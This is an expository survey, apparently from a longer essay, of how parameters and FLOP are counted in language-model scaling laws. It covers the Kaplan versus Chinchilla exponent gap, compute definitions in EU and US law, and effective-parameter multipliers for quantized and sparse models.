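If ω were zero, this would reduce to the earlier rule that αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and the best N would be a power of C. With ω in the equation, no single power will do. One can still ask how steeply the best N rises with C near a particular size, which gives a local exponent. Using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula that Pearce and Song derived for it gives these values:

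| Non-embedding parameters | Embeddings as a share of the total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 75% | 0.98 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.5% | 0.53 |
| 100 billion | 0.2% | 0.51 |

For much smaller models the local exponent falls back towards 0.76, so a straight line through models of all these sizes would have an intermediate slope. To find it, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves for 20 models and fitted a power law to the best of them. The models ranged from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, roughly the range in the study by Kaplan and colleagues. The exponent was 0.78 with the re-estimated constants and 0.74 with those Hoffmann and colleagues had published. When all parameters are counted, the same formula gives 0.51 and 0.46. A study could therefore report an exponent close to 0.73 even if the Chinchilla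 formula were exactly true.

The calculation is weak because it applies the formula to models with a few hundred parameters, when the smallest Chinchilla models had tens of millions. Pearce and Song therefore trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters on up to 524 million tokens of text from books. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

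They also used these small models to test the learning-rate explanation. With the best fixed learning rate for each model and the full parameter count, the exponent was 0.49. A single decaying schedule per model, as in the earlier study, lowered it to 0.46. Six schedules of different lengths per model, as in the later study, brought it back to 0.49. If the learning-rate explanation were right, switching from one schedule to six should have lowered the exponent. The worst practice they tried, using the same learning rate for every model, gave 0.58. Careless training can therefore distort the result, but by much less than changing how parameters were counted did. The test used only five tiny models, which is not much evidence on its own. The models also had a context of only 16 tokens, though the researchers found no sign that this mattered.

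### Removing the errors one at a time

Porian and colleagues took the slower approach of training the models again, in more than 900 runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. Their compute budgets were roughly a thousand times those of the five-model experiment. They trained on OpenWebText2, which resembles the Reddit-linked web pages in the earlier study, and on RefinedWeb, a larger collection closer to the web text used to train Chinchilla. They began by imitating the earlier study, then added corrections one at a time, keeping each one.

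| Correction | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reproduction) | 0.864 | 0.835 | 5 to 2,617 |
| Count the head | 0.699 | 0.706 | 8 to 262 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 55 |
| Match the decay to the length of the run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 7 to 42 |
| Tune the optimizer, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 11 to 22 |

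The reproduction gives an exponent close to the unadjusted 0.88, and its best ratio of tokens to parameters varies about five-hundredfold across the compute budgets. In the last row, the ratio varies by only a factor of two, and on RefinedWeb it stays between 14 and 16.

In the earlier study, every model's learning rate rose throughout the first 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens. This warmup was a small part of a long run, but for a small model on a small budget it could be longer than the best length for the entire run. Such a model had to train on extra tokens to get past the warmup. The study's estimate of the best number of tokens was therefore too high at low budgets and grew little as the budget rose, which left most of the extra compute for a bigger model. Porian and colleagues fixed this by making the warmup last one token per parameter.

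Matching the decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this correction essential. In the final step, the team dropped the decay again and tuned the batch size, the learning rate and another setting of the training algorithm separately for each model size. The earlier study had used batches of 524,288 tokens throughout, so a small model on its best budget got only a few hundred updates. After tuning, the smallest model used batches of about 41,000 tokens. The team then extrapolated from its largest budget to Chinchilla's, which was about 23,000 times as large, and predicted a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's.

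### How much of the gap comes from counting

Pearce and Song attribute the gap primarily to how parameters were counted, combined with the small size of the models, and think other differences probably play a minor part. The corrections by Porian and colleagues suggest that counting explains a smaller share of the gap. On OpenWebText2, counting the head accounted for 0.165 of a total fall of 0.346, or 48 per cent. On RefinedWeb it accounted for 38 per cent. The warmup accounted for another 28 to 31 per cent, and the decay and tuning for the rest.

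Some of this difference arises because the two groups tried to explain different numbers. Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88, while Pearce and Song aimed for 0.73, which already included a correction for batch size. But the two accounts also differ on how to reach 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but reintroduced both the long warmup and the omission of the head, they got 0.717 on RefinedWeb. On their account, it takes both errors to get from 0.50 to about 0.73, whereas Pearce and Song get there, or slightly beyond, with the count alone.

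The range of model sizes probably explains much of this. The artificial training curves include models in which the embedding table is hundreds of times as large as the rest, and Porian and colleagues trained no such models. How parameters are counted matters more when a fit includes more tiny models. Measuring exactly how much each cause contributed would require the original training runs. On the evidence from both groups, the parameter count is the largest single cause and learning-rate decay is a small one. Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right if they meant "schedule" to include the warmup, which Porian and colleagues consider a plausible but less likely reading.

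These errors could not be detected from how well the power law fit the data. On OpenWebText2, R² was 0.998 both in the reproduction with every error in place and in the fully corrected version, meaning that the power law accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the best model size. The best loss at each compute budget did not reveal the errors either. Poor training settings made the small models' losses too high, and leaving out the head made their compute too low. These two errors almost cancelled, so the uncorrected and fully corrected curves of loss against compute nearly coincide.

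Porian and colleagues repeated their analysis with a measure of model size that also reflects the compute used by attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. The exponents barely changed, because the new measure was an almost constant multiple of their usual count, between 1.1 and 1.2 for nearly every model. Leaving out the head, by contrast, lowered the count by 8 per cent for their largest model and by 94 per cent for their smallest.

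### One set of runs, three exponents

The choice between counts gets harder when the embedding layer and the head have separate tables. Pearce and Song want to count the embeddings because they hold learned information about the meanings of words. Porian and colleagues leave the embeddings out but count the head, because running it takes compute. Both approaches add the same number to N when the embedding layer and the head share one table, but with separate tables Pearce and Song's count is higher because it includes both.

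Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, provide a case of this kind. In a spiking network, the units pass on pulses that are either on or off instead of graded numbers, which could save energy on suitable chips. The three authors trained 19 such models on educational web text at four compute budgets, between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two tables held between 15 and 67 per cent of the parameters. They then fitted the exponent with three different counts:

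- leaving out both tables gave 0.748
- counting only the output table gave 0.624
- counting both gave 0.556

These figures span nearly the whole gap between the two original studies' results, though they all come from the same models and losses. The fits were equally good, each with an R² of about 0.996, but this is a weak test with only four budgets. When Saunders and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula instead, they got 0.745, 0.644 and 0.595.

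Each of the three exponents is somewhat uncertain. When one budget at a time was left out, the lowest exponent ranged from 0.532 to 0.615, and the exponent with only the output table stayed 0.06 to 0.07 higher throughout. Sampling error can therefore shift all three values together without closing the gaps between them.

Saunders and colleagues use the total count as their main measure and describe the higher exponents as largely an artifact of counting. The quality of the fit can't justify that choice, and other researchers have chosen differently. Porian and colleagues report that DeepSeek compared three measures of model size, and that the one that best predicted the loss of large models included attention and left out the head. Pearce and Song list seven studies that followed the earlier convention and three that used totals. Even Hoffmann and colleagues may have been inconsistent, since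 their third method appears to count the embeddings and ignore attention, while the other two do roughly the opposite.

### Do the counts agree in large models?

A defender of N could answer that all this concerns small models. The embeddings' share of the total shrinks towards zero as models grow, according to Pearce and Song's formula. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, so an embedding table for a vocabulary of 32,000 would hold 262 million numbers, less than 0.4 per cent of the total. Two teams that counted parameters differently would report almost the same N at that size. Porian and colleagues concede that the other problems fade too, because any fixed warmup eventually becomes a small part of the run and large models are less sensitive to the training settings.

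This justifies using N to describe a large model, but it does little to justify the laws, because researchers fit them to small models and use them to choose the size of large ones. Even if everyone agrees on how many parameters Chinchilla has, a team relying on an exponent of 0.73 would have chosen a model over ten times as big. The error comes from the small models, where the counts differ, and grows with extrapolation to larger ones.

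The two counts should give the same exponent for very large models, so the better count for small models is the one that already gives that exponent. The total count comes close. It gave 0.49 for models with under 5 million parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.50 with models of up to 16 billion. The non-embedding count gave 0.74 for the same small models and, if the Chinchilla formula holds, must fall towards 0.51 as models grow. In Goodman's terms, the total count is more projectible for this purpose, even though both counts fit the small models equally well.

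The total count may not be right for every purpose. For models trained nearly to convergence, plotting loss against the non-embedding count put networks of different depths on one curve, and neither of the 2024 papers overturned that result. One explanation for both findings is that an extra parameter in the embedding table may reduce the loss less than one in the layers, though in the head it takes just as much compute to run. If so, N adds together parameters that reduce the loss by different amounts, and the total count works well for dividing up compute partly because it tracks how much compute the parameters use.

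The agreement also depends on what else changes as models grow. Because ω is proportional to vocabulary size, a model with four times the vocabulary needs eight times as many non-embedding parameters before its embedding table falls to the same share of the total. Some ambiguities in N don't shrink as models grow. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so at any size its total parameter count can be many times the number it uses per token.

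## Counting floating-point operations in one training run

Researchers usually calculate training compute as 6ND, so any ambiguity in N carries over into C. Counting operations is also ambiguous in ways that would remain even if everyone agreed on what to count as a parameter. Chinchilla's training run, estimated as 6ND = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, is a good example.

### Where the factor of 6 comes from

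Most of a transformer's parameters are entries in matrices. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix W and passes on the result, y = Wx. To get one number in y, the chip multiplies each entry in a row of W by the matching number in x and adds up the products. Each parameter therefore takes one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the 2N operations per token of the forward pass.

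The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. At each layer the chip starts with a list g, which gives the sensitivity of the loss to each number in y, and does two calculations:

- It multiplies g by W with the rows and columns swapped. This gives the sensitivity of the loss to each number in x, which the chip needs when it reaches the layer before.
- It multiplies every number in g by every number in x. This gives the sensitivity to each entry in W, which the chip adds to a running total for the batch.

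Each of the two calculations again takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass uses 4N operations per token and the whole step uses 6N.

This count leaves out the parameter update, which takes perhaps a dozen operations per parameter. The update happens only once per batch, and with a batch of 1.5 million tokens, the other work comes to 9 million operations per parameter, so leaving out the update barely changes the total.

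### One run, several totals

Other ways of counting give these results for the same run:

| Way of counting | FLOP | Ratio to 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 5.88 × 10²³ | 1.00 |
| One operation per multiply-add (3ND) | 2.94 × 10²³ | 0.50 |
| 6ND without the output layer | 5.86 × 10²³ | 0.996 |
| 6ND plus attention, earlier tokens only | 5.99 × 10²³ | 1.02 |
| 6ND plus attention, all pairs of tokens | 6.11 × 10²³ | 1.04 |
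| 6ND plus a second forward pass (8ND) | 7.84 × 10²³ | 1.33 |
| 1.1 million chip-hours at 30% of peak speed | 3.68 × 10²³ | 0.63 |
| 1.1 million chip-hours at 50% of peak speed | 6.14 × 10²³ | 1.04 |
| 1.1 million chip-hours at full peak speed | 1.23 × 10²⁴ | 2.09 |

The largest difference among the first six rows comes from how an operation is defined. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the product to a third in a single step, called a fused multiply-add. MathWorld's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* lists this step, along with addition and multiplication, among the basic operations required by IEEE 754, the technical standard for floating-point arithmetic. By that standard, a multiply-add is one operation and 3ND is a valid count. Work on scaling laws nearly always counts it as two, while many older papers on image recognition counted it as one and still called the result FLOPs.

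The attention rows add work that involves no parameters. In attention, the model compares each token with the others in its context and uses the scores to take a weighted sum. In each layer this takes about 4 × (context length) × (width) operations per token in the forward pass. For Chinchilla, with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 2,048 tokens, that is 5.4 billion operations per token, compared with 140 billion for the parameters. But a language model may use only earlier tokens to predict the next one, so about half of these comparisons contribute nothing and belong in the count only if the chip performs them.

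Activation checkpointing saves memory by discarding some of the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *$100K or 100 Days*). Recalculating all of them adds a second forward pass, which raises the count from 6N to 8N operations per token, although the trained model is the same apart from rounding.

The output layer makes almost no difference for a model this large. It matters more for the 170-million-parameter models in *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (Utpala, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which write text by repeatedly correcting random tokens. For a sequence of 1,024 tokens, 6ND gives 1,042 billion operations. Counting every term gives 1,112 billion, but leaving out the input and output tables reduces this to 638 billion. The full count is debatable because it includes 237 billion operations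 for multiplying by the whole input table. Looking up rows instead would reduce the full count to 875 billion.

### Counting from the hardware

The last three rows of the table start from the machines. The formula is

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization,

where utilization is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips reach on average. Suppose engineers repeated the Chinchilla run on A100s, a type of data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and logged 1.1 million chip-hours. Khandelwal and colleagues give the A100's peak speed as 310 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 50 per cent utilization, the total is

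1.1 million × 3,600 × 310 trillion × 0.5 = 6.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

Engineers commonly calculate utilization by dividing 6ND by the product of the run's length and the chips' combined peak speed. Putting that figure into the hardware formula returns 6ND, so the formula often doesn't provide an independent check, unlike the thermocouple used to check alcohol thermometers. Engineers can instead measure utilization with the chips' activity counters, which also count recalculated results, or they can assume a value.

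An assumed utilization can be far off. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate compute under the EU's AI Act, using eight unnamed models as examples. For "Model H", a language model with 1 billion parameters, the Commission multiplies 370,000 chip-hours by a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 50 per cent, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than was used to train Chinchilla, which has 70 times as many parameters. For 6ND to give the same total, Model H would have to have trained on 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the list. More likely, the chips ran well below half their peak speed or spent part of the time on something other than training this one model.

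### Operations at different precisions

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, in binary, and an exponent that sets its size. The formats used in training range from 64 bits per number down to 4. Nvidia's published peak speeds for the H100, the successor to the A100, rise as the numbers get shorter:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) |
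|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 53 | 67 |
| 32-bit, in TF32 mode | 11 | 495 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 11 | 989 |
| 8-bit | 3 or 4 | 1,979 |

Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, added 4-bit arithmetic at about twice the 8-bit speed.

There are two main reasons for this. First, shorter numbers need smaller multipliers, so many more of them fit on the same area of silicon. The schoolbook method takes one small product for each pair of digits, so multiplying two 11-digit numbers takes 121 small products, while multiplying two 4-digit numbers takes only 16. Second, shorter numbers take up less memory, so the chip can fetch more of them at once. TF32 mode shows the second effect almost by itself. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, the chip stores 32-bit numbers in this mode but ignores the last 13 bits when it multiplies. This leaves as many significant digits as FP16 has, but TF32 runs at only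 half the speed of FP16.

Even "a 32-bit operation" can mean different things. TF32 mode uses full precision for additions but lower precision for multiplications, so a single multiply-add can mix two precisions. Weighting each operation could correct for this, but there is no obvious set of weights, because going from FP16 to 8 bits halves the memory each number needs, doubles the H100's peak speed and cuts the number of one-bit products in each multiplication by a factor of at least seven. Counting all operations equally is simple, but a switch from 16 to 8 bits can then double the compute of a run without adding chips or time. The extra operations may or may not lower the loss as much as 16-bit ones would.

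Differences in architecture raise a similar problem. In the spiking networks that Saunders and colleagues trained, the chip multiplies parameters only by 1 or 0, for a pulse or no pulse. Suitable hardware can therefore replace the multiplications with additions and skip the zeros, but a count based on 6ND would still include every multiplication. For looped networks, 6ND is too low. In the models that Utpala and colleagues trained, the data pass through two of the 12 layers several times, which adds operations without adding parameters.

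### Time and energy

Two calculations with the same number of operations at the same precision can take very different amounts of time on the same chip. Each second, an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can read about 2 trillion bytes from that memory and do 310 trillion operations. To reach that rate of operations, it has to do about 150 operations for every byte it reads.

If a chip multiplies a large matrix of 16-bit parameters by the list of numbers for one token, it performs two operations for each two-byte parameter, or one operation per byte. It then spends nearly all its time waiting for data and runs at less than 1 per cent of its peak speed. If it processes 1,000 tokens together, it can use each parameter 1,000 times after reading it once, and its speed is limited by arithmetic instead. The number of operations per token is the same in both cases, but the first can take more than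 a hundred times as long per token.

Energy use varies for the same reason. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take a hundred or more times as much energy as multiplying it, so the energy used by a calculation depends heavily on how often it fetches data from memory.

Researchers often call one model more efficient than another based on its parameter count, FLOP or speed. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani et al., 2022) argues that these measures can rank models differently. A very deep network may need no more operations than a wide one but run more slowly, because more layers must run in sequence. Sharing parameters between layers reduces the parameter count but not the number of operations. The paper therefore recommends reporting several measures together.

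Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long university researchers would need to train well-known models. They first predicted each training time by dividing the model's FLOP by the peak speed of the chips. For Pythia, a family of openly available language models, training with default settings took six times as long as predicted. The causes they list include memory bandwidth, the chips' caches and the tendency of automatic tools to count only matrix multiplications. They then searched for the fastest settings that left the training recipe unchanged, and these ran 4.3 times faster on average.

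The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model would take 41 days to train on four A100s with default settings and 18 days with the best settings. Both runs would do the same training, so 6ND is the same for both. Estimating compute from chip-hours, with the same utilization assumed for both runs, would give a figure 2.3 times as high for the slower run.

This counts against the idea that C measures effort in general, but not against using C to predict loss. The loss depends on what the training algorithm calculates, whether or not the chip had to wait for data.

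### Errors in recent studies

Researchers rarely count operations by hand, and the tools and datasets they rely on can be wrong. In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) did more than 6,000 training runs of models that make predictions from tables of data. For part of the work they counted operations with the software tool calflops, but later found that it had left out the attention products. They derived their own formula and recalculated the counts for the affected runs.

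Their formula also shows how large the omission can be. When their widest model processes a table with 1,200 rows and 16 features, with half the rows labelled, the attention products make up 56 per cent of the operations in each layer. The true count is then about 2.3 times the count from a tool that omits them. For a table with 100 rows and 2 features, the ratio is only 1.1. The study's main finding was that the best table size grows with compute, so an error that grows with table size could have distorted the result.

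The team had evaluated its models at fixed compute milestones, but after the correction many of the evaluations no longer fell on those milestones. To compare the runs, the researchers had to interpolate between neighbouring evaluations.

*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic mistake. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can discover scaling laws from records of past experiments. In one version, the agent sees a catalogue of experiments and has to buy each result at a price, normally its training compute. One of the 30 catalogues, which are drawn from 14 sources, covers models for Portuguese text. Its "cost_flops" column contained the parameter count, so training a model on ten times as many tokens would not raise the price of the result.

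Meng and colleagues therefore graded the costs by where they came from:

- C3: the source reported the FLOP
- C2: someone derived the FLOP from documented assumptions
- C1: the figure measures something else, such as the parameter count
- C0: no cost is available

Only two of the sources for which Meng and colleagues could total the compute earned the top grade. For 12 of the catalogues, they had calculated the compute themselves as 6ND, and the stored compute column in another catalogue also turned out to be 6ND. They conclude that the estimates are good enough to compare compute use within a task but not across tasks.

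When a dataset's compute column is 6ND, a good fit between loss and C shows only that one particular combination of N and D works well. It can't provide evidence about whether C is a natural quantity beyond what N and D already provide.

### The unit in law

Lawmakers have had to define the unit too, because several laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (quoted in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*). Read literally, this could count a multiply-add as one operation if the chip fuses it, two if the multiplication and addition count separately, or three if storing the result (an assignment) also counts. For Chinchilla, these readings give 2.9, 5.9 and 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

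The Commission's guidelines offer C ≈ 6PD, with P for parameters, as an approximation for some large language models. They also permit the hardware formula. Providers can choose either method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. They must count all operations equally, whatever the precision, but may leave out recalculated intermediate results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission had first proposed 10²² and raised the figure after a public consultation, according to a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

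A footnote in the guidelines seems to contain a mistake. It says 6PD works for large models because attention then adds little computation, and it calls a model large if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Kaplan and colleagues stated this condition for the model's width. For a context of 131,072 tokens, the footnote's threshold is only about 11,000 parameters, which every modern language model easily exceeds. But at that length, attention would more than double the operations per token for a model of Chinchilla's shape, even counting only attention to earlier tokens. The effect on a whole run is usually smaller, because developers tend to use such long contexts only in the last part of training.

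American texts use a broader unit. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) uses the same threshold and phrase. This wording covers training with 8-bit integers, which the European definition might not cover. Taken literally, it also covers the integer arithmetic a chip does to track memory addresses, which nobody includes in an estimate.

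Which operations count as training can matter more than any of this. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission wants providers to add up all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A provider that generates 100 samples of artificial text and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the text is publicly accessible. It may also leave out the compute for a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used for training, and for experiments that only taught its staff something. These exclusions have practical reasons. For example, a provider may be unable to tell public artificial text from other public text. Still, two models with identical parameters could have different legal totals, depending on whether a dataset was public.

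### When a factor of two matters

A defender of FLOP could say that these differences are small compared with the range of the data, since the runs in the tabular study alone span four orders of magnitude. An error that multiplies every count by the same factor, like a change of unit, does not affect the exponent.

Even mixing two conventions can be harmless. If a team enters its budget in FLOP into a formula for the best model size that was fitted in multiply-adds, the budget looks twice as large as it is, and the team picks a model about 1.4 times too big. At Chinchilla's budget, the Chinchilla formula with Epoch AI's constants predicts a loss only about 0.001 nats above the minimum for that model, because the loss changes very little near the optimum. The legal category wouldn't change either, because every total in the table for the Chinchilla run lies between the two European thresholds.

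This defence holds if the error is about the same for every run. When the error changes with scale, it changes the exponent, as it did when Kaplan and colleagues left out the output layer. Hog and colleagues might have had the same problem with larger tables, and so might anyone who uses 6ND to compare runs with short and long contexts.

The defence also fails when researchers compare two methods that differ by only a small factor. Utpala and colleagues report that looping let a model reach the same loss on one dataset with up to 2.8 times fewer operations, counting those for the input and output tables. Leaving the tables out greatly lowers the ordinary model's count but doesn't change the number of operations that looping adds, so the factor falls to 2.2 or 2.3. Looping still has the advantage, but a method with a true advantage of 1.2 times could appear better or worse than its rival depending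 on which operations are counted. The result also shows that operations don't screen off architecture, since the looped model needed fewer of them by either count.

Small errors can also change which side of a threshold a model falls on. Six of the Commission's eight example models lie within a factor of two of the 10²³ FLOP threshold. The Commission's formula puts five language models above it, but four of them would fall below if the formula counted a multiply-add as one operation instead of two. Model B, an image generator, used 200,000 chip-hours. At the assumed utilization of 50 per cent, that comes to 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the threshold, but at 45 per cent it would be just below.

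## Effective parameters and effective data

When a scaling law fails for some new kind of model, researchers seldom abandon it. They usually keep the formula and correct one of the counts. With a corrected N, the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + A/(mN)^α + B/D^β

where m is a multiplier for something the raw count leaves out, such as the precision of the parameters. The product mN is the effective parameter count. A model with a billion parameters and a multiplier of 0.7 should reach the same loss as an ordinary model with 700 million.

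Finding an m for a single model is easy. Suppose its loss is higher by ΔL than that of an ordinary model with the same N and D. Solving for m gives

m = (1/N) × (N^−α + ΔL/A)^(−1/α)

The formula gives a value of m whatever raised the loss, so a bad learning rate or a bug in the training code also lowers the effective parameter count. For one model, m only restates the loss, much like the invented quantity Z = 1/L. It begins to be meaningful when one value holds for models of many sizes and for different amounts of text, and more so if someone can calculate it without using the loss.

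### Precision as a loss of parameters

Engineers save time and memory by rounding the numbers in a model to fewer bits, which they call quantization. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. The models had 30 to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. When the team rounded only the weights (the parameters themselves), this formula fitted well:

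N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

P is the number of bits, and γ describes how sensitive the model is to rounding. The first few bits matter a lot and later ones hardly at all, so the bracket approaches 1 as P grows.

The team also rounded the activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) and the stored results that attention reuses. Each adds a bracket to the formula, and the three brackets are multiplied together. Multiplying them assumes that the effects do not interact. The evidence supports this, because constants that the team fitted by rounding one part at a time predicted the losses of models with several rounded parts about as well as constants fitted to all the runs together.

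An appendix gives the constants and mentions an offset, n, that the main text leaves out to keep the notation simple. The appendix is unclear about the offset's sign, but only one choice reproduces the paper's other results:

1 − e^(n − P/γ)

For the weights, γ is 2.67 and n is 0.30. With 4-bit weights, e^(0.30 − 4/2.67) is about 0.30, so a model with a billion parameters counts as having 700 million. With the study's values of A and α, the size term in its loss rises by 0.029 nats, from 0.146 to 0.175. If all three parts use 4 bits, the multiplier on the parameter count is 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.19, and the loss rises by 0.186 nats.

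Leaving out the offsets would give 0.64 instead of 0.19 and would also change the recommended precision. Kumar and colleagues take training compute to be proportional to N × D × P, so halving the precision allows twice as many parameters for the same compute and data. The best precision is therefore the one with the highest ratio of m to P. This is about 7 bits with the offsets, consistent with the 7 to 8 bits they recommend, but would be between 3 and 4 bits without them. However, the offsets also make the bracket for 3-bit activations slightly negative, and a model can't have a negative number of parameters. Kumar and colleagues had excluded runs with 3-bit activations from the fit because many of them diverged.

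The losses don't show very clearly that low precision reduces the effective parameter count and not something else. Kumar and colleagues compared several formulas on held-out runs. The formula in which low precision reduced the effective parameter count had an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for one in which it reduced the effective amount of data and 0.84 for one in which it reduced both, by separate amounts. They chose the first partly because it was simpler and easier to interpret.

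They needed a different correction for models whose weights are rounded only after training. The damage from this rounding grew with the number of training tokens, until further training made the rounded model worse. No fixed multiplier on N can produce that result, so they added a separate term to the loss.

### One precision, several multipliers

The value of m doesn't depend on the number format alone. Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, also used 4-bit numbers but got a very different value with a new training method. Before rounding, their method transforms the numbers so that they follow a bell curve more closely, then picks the grid that best suits that curve. It also ignores updates based on numbers that rounding has moved too far. They fitted a separate m for each precision instead of assuming a curve, and set m to 1 for 16 bits. The last column shows how many effective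 parameters fit into a given amount of memory, compared with 16 bits.

| Bits per weight and activation | m, Kumar and colleagues | m, QuEST | QuEST: effective parameters for the same memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 2 | – | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 3 | – | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

At 4 bits, QuEST's multiplier is three times the earlier one, and the best precision moves from about 8 bits to about 4. Both teams' results could be correct. By the test that Regnault applied to thermometers, m can't be a property of 4-bit numbers alone, but it could be a property of a number format together with a training method. The value of 1.02 at 8 bits is harder to accept, because rounding can't create parameters. Either the fit is off by 2 per cent or m includes some other benefit of the method.

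Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, used Kumar and colleagues' curve, but for weights only and without an offset. They trained models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters and compared two ways of choosing the levels to which weights are rounded. γ was 3.71 with evenly spaced levels and 3.32 with levels placed where the weights cluster, which means rounding does less damage with the second method. At a little over 4 bits, the multipliers are 0.67 and 0.72.

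These numbers are hard to compare because the two fits also differ in α and β. Both fits should have the same exponents, since the two formats should behave almost identically at high precision. But α is 0.55 with even spacing and 0.63 with clustered levels, while β is 0.46 and 0.40. By the formula for the best model size, N should then grow as C^0.46 in the first fit and as C^0.39 in the second. The exponents are probably imprecise, because the study used only three model sizes. But in a joint fit, an error in α also shifts γ, so a given number of effective parameters doesn't mean the same thing in both fits.

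Maskey and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed amount of memory, the lowest precision that trains stably is best. But the curve they chose has no offset, so (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P falls as P rises for every possible γ. Fitting this curve would therefore have made the fewest bits look best whatever the losses had been.

They also tested the conclusion directly by training three models that take up about the same memory: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. Both low-precision models beat the 16-bit model on all 12 benchmarks, and the 1-bit model beat the 4-bit model on nine. This test is better evidence than the curve, although the larger models also used more training compute.

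### Predicting the multiplier without the loss

In *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025), Frantar, Evci and colleagues used the same kind of multiplier for sparse models, in which many parameters are zero. They fit one value for each type of compression. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025), Panferov, Volkova and colleagues tried to predict these values from the format alone.

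They take random numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, put them into the format and calculate the average squared error, which they call GMSE. This requires no language model. The multiplier is then

m = L × tanh(F × log_{1/4}(GMSE))^C

In this formula, L, C and F are fitted constants, and L and C do not stand for loss and compute. An extra bit halves the grid's step width, which cuts the squared error to roughly a quarter. The logarithm of the squared error to base 1/4 therefore works like a count of useful bits, so an error of 1/256 gives 4. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

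On runs with rounded weights, this formula had a fitting error of 0.0021, compared with 0.0019 for a separate multiplier at each precision and 0.0045 for the curve that Kumar and colleagues used. So measuring a format's error in rounding random numbers works almost as well as fitting its multiplier to the losses. The multipliers also combine by multiplication, as they should. For example, a model with 4-bit weights, half of them zero, has roughly the multiplier for 4 bits times the multiplier for half the weights being zero.

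These are good reasons to think that m measures something, but Panferov and colleagues go too far in calling it an intrinsic property of the format. They refit the three constants for each type of compression, and with an older training method m levels off below 1 however many bits the weights have. The rounding error depends only on the format, but its effect on the loss depends on how the model is trained.

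Another correction for sparse models needs no fitted multiplier. *The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) studies models that lose parameters during training and replaces N with the average parameter count over the whole run. A model that shrinks steadily from 1 billion parameters to 400 million would count as having 700 million. In four pairs of sparse and ordinary models with matching averages and token counts, the final losses were similar. The average can be calculated before the loss is known, so the losses could have differed. The correction may work partly because it tracks compute, since six times the average, multiplied by D, is the number of operations that involve the remaining parameters.

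Theory might show whether rounding changes the effective number of parameters, the effective amount of data, or both. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analyse a much simpler model than a transformer. With integer formats, the rounding error is about equally large for all numbers, and this reduces the effective size of the model. With floating-point formats, the error grows with the size of the number, and the model's effective size stays about the same. Both kinds of rounding reduce the effective amount of data and add an error of their own.

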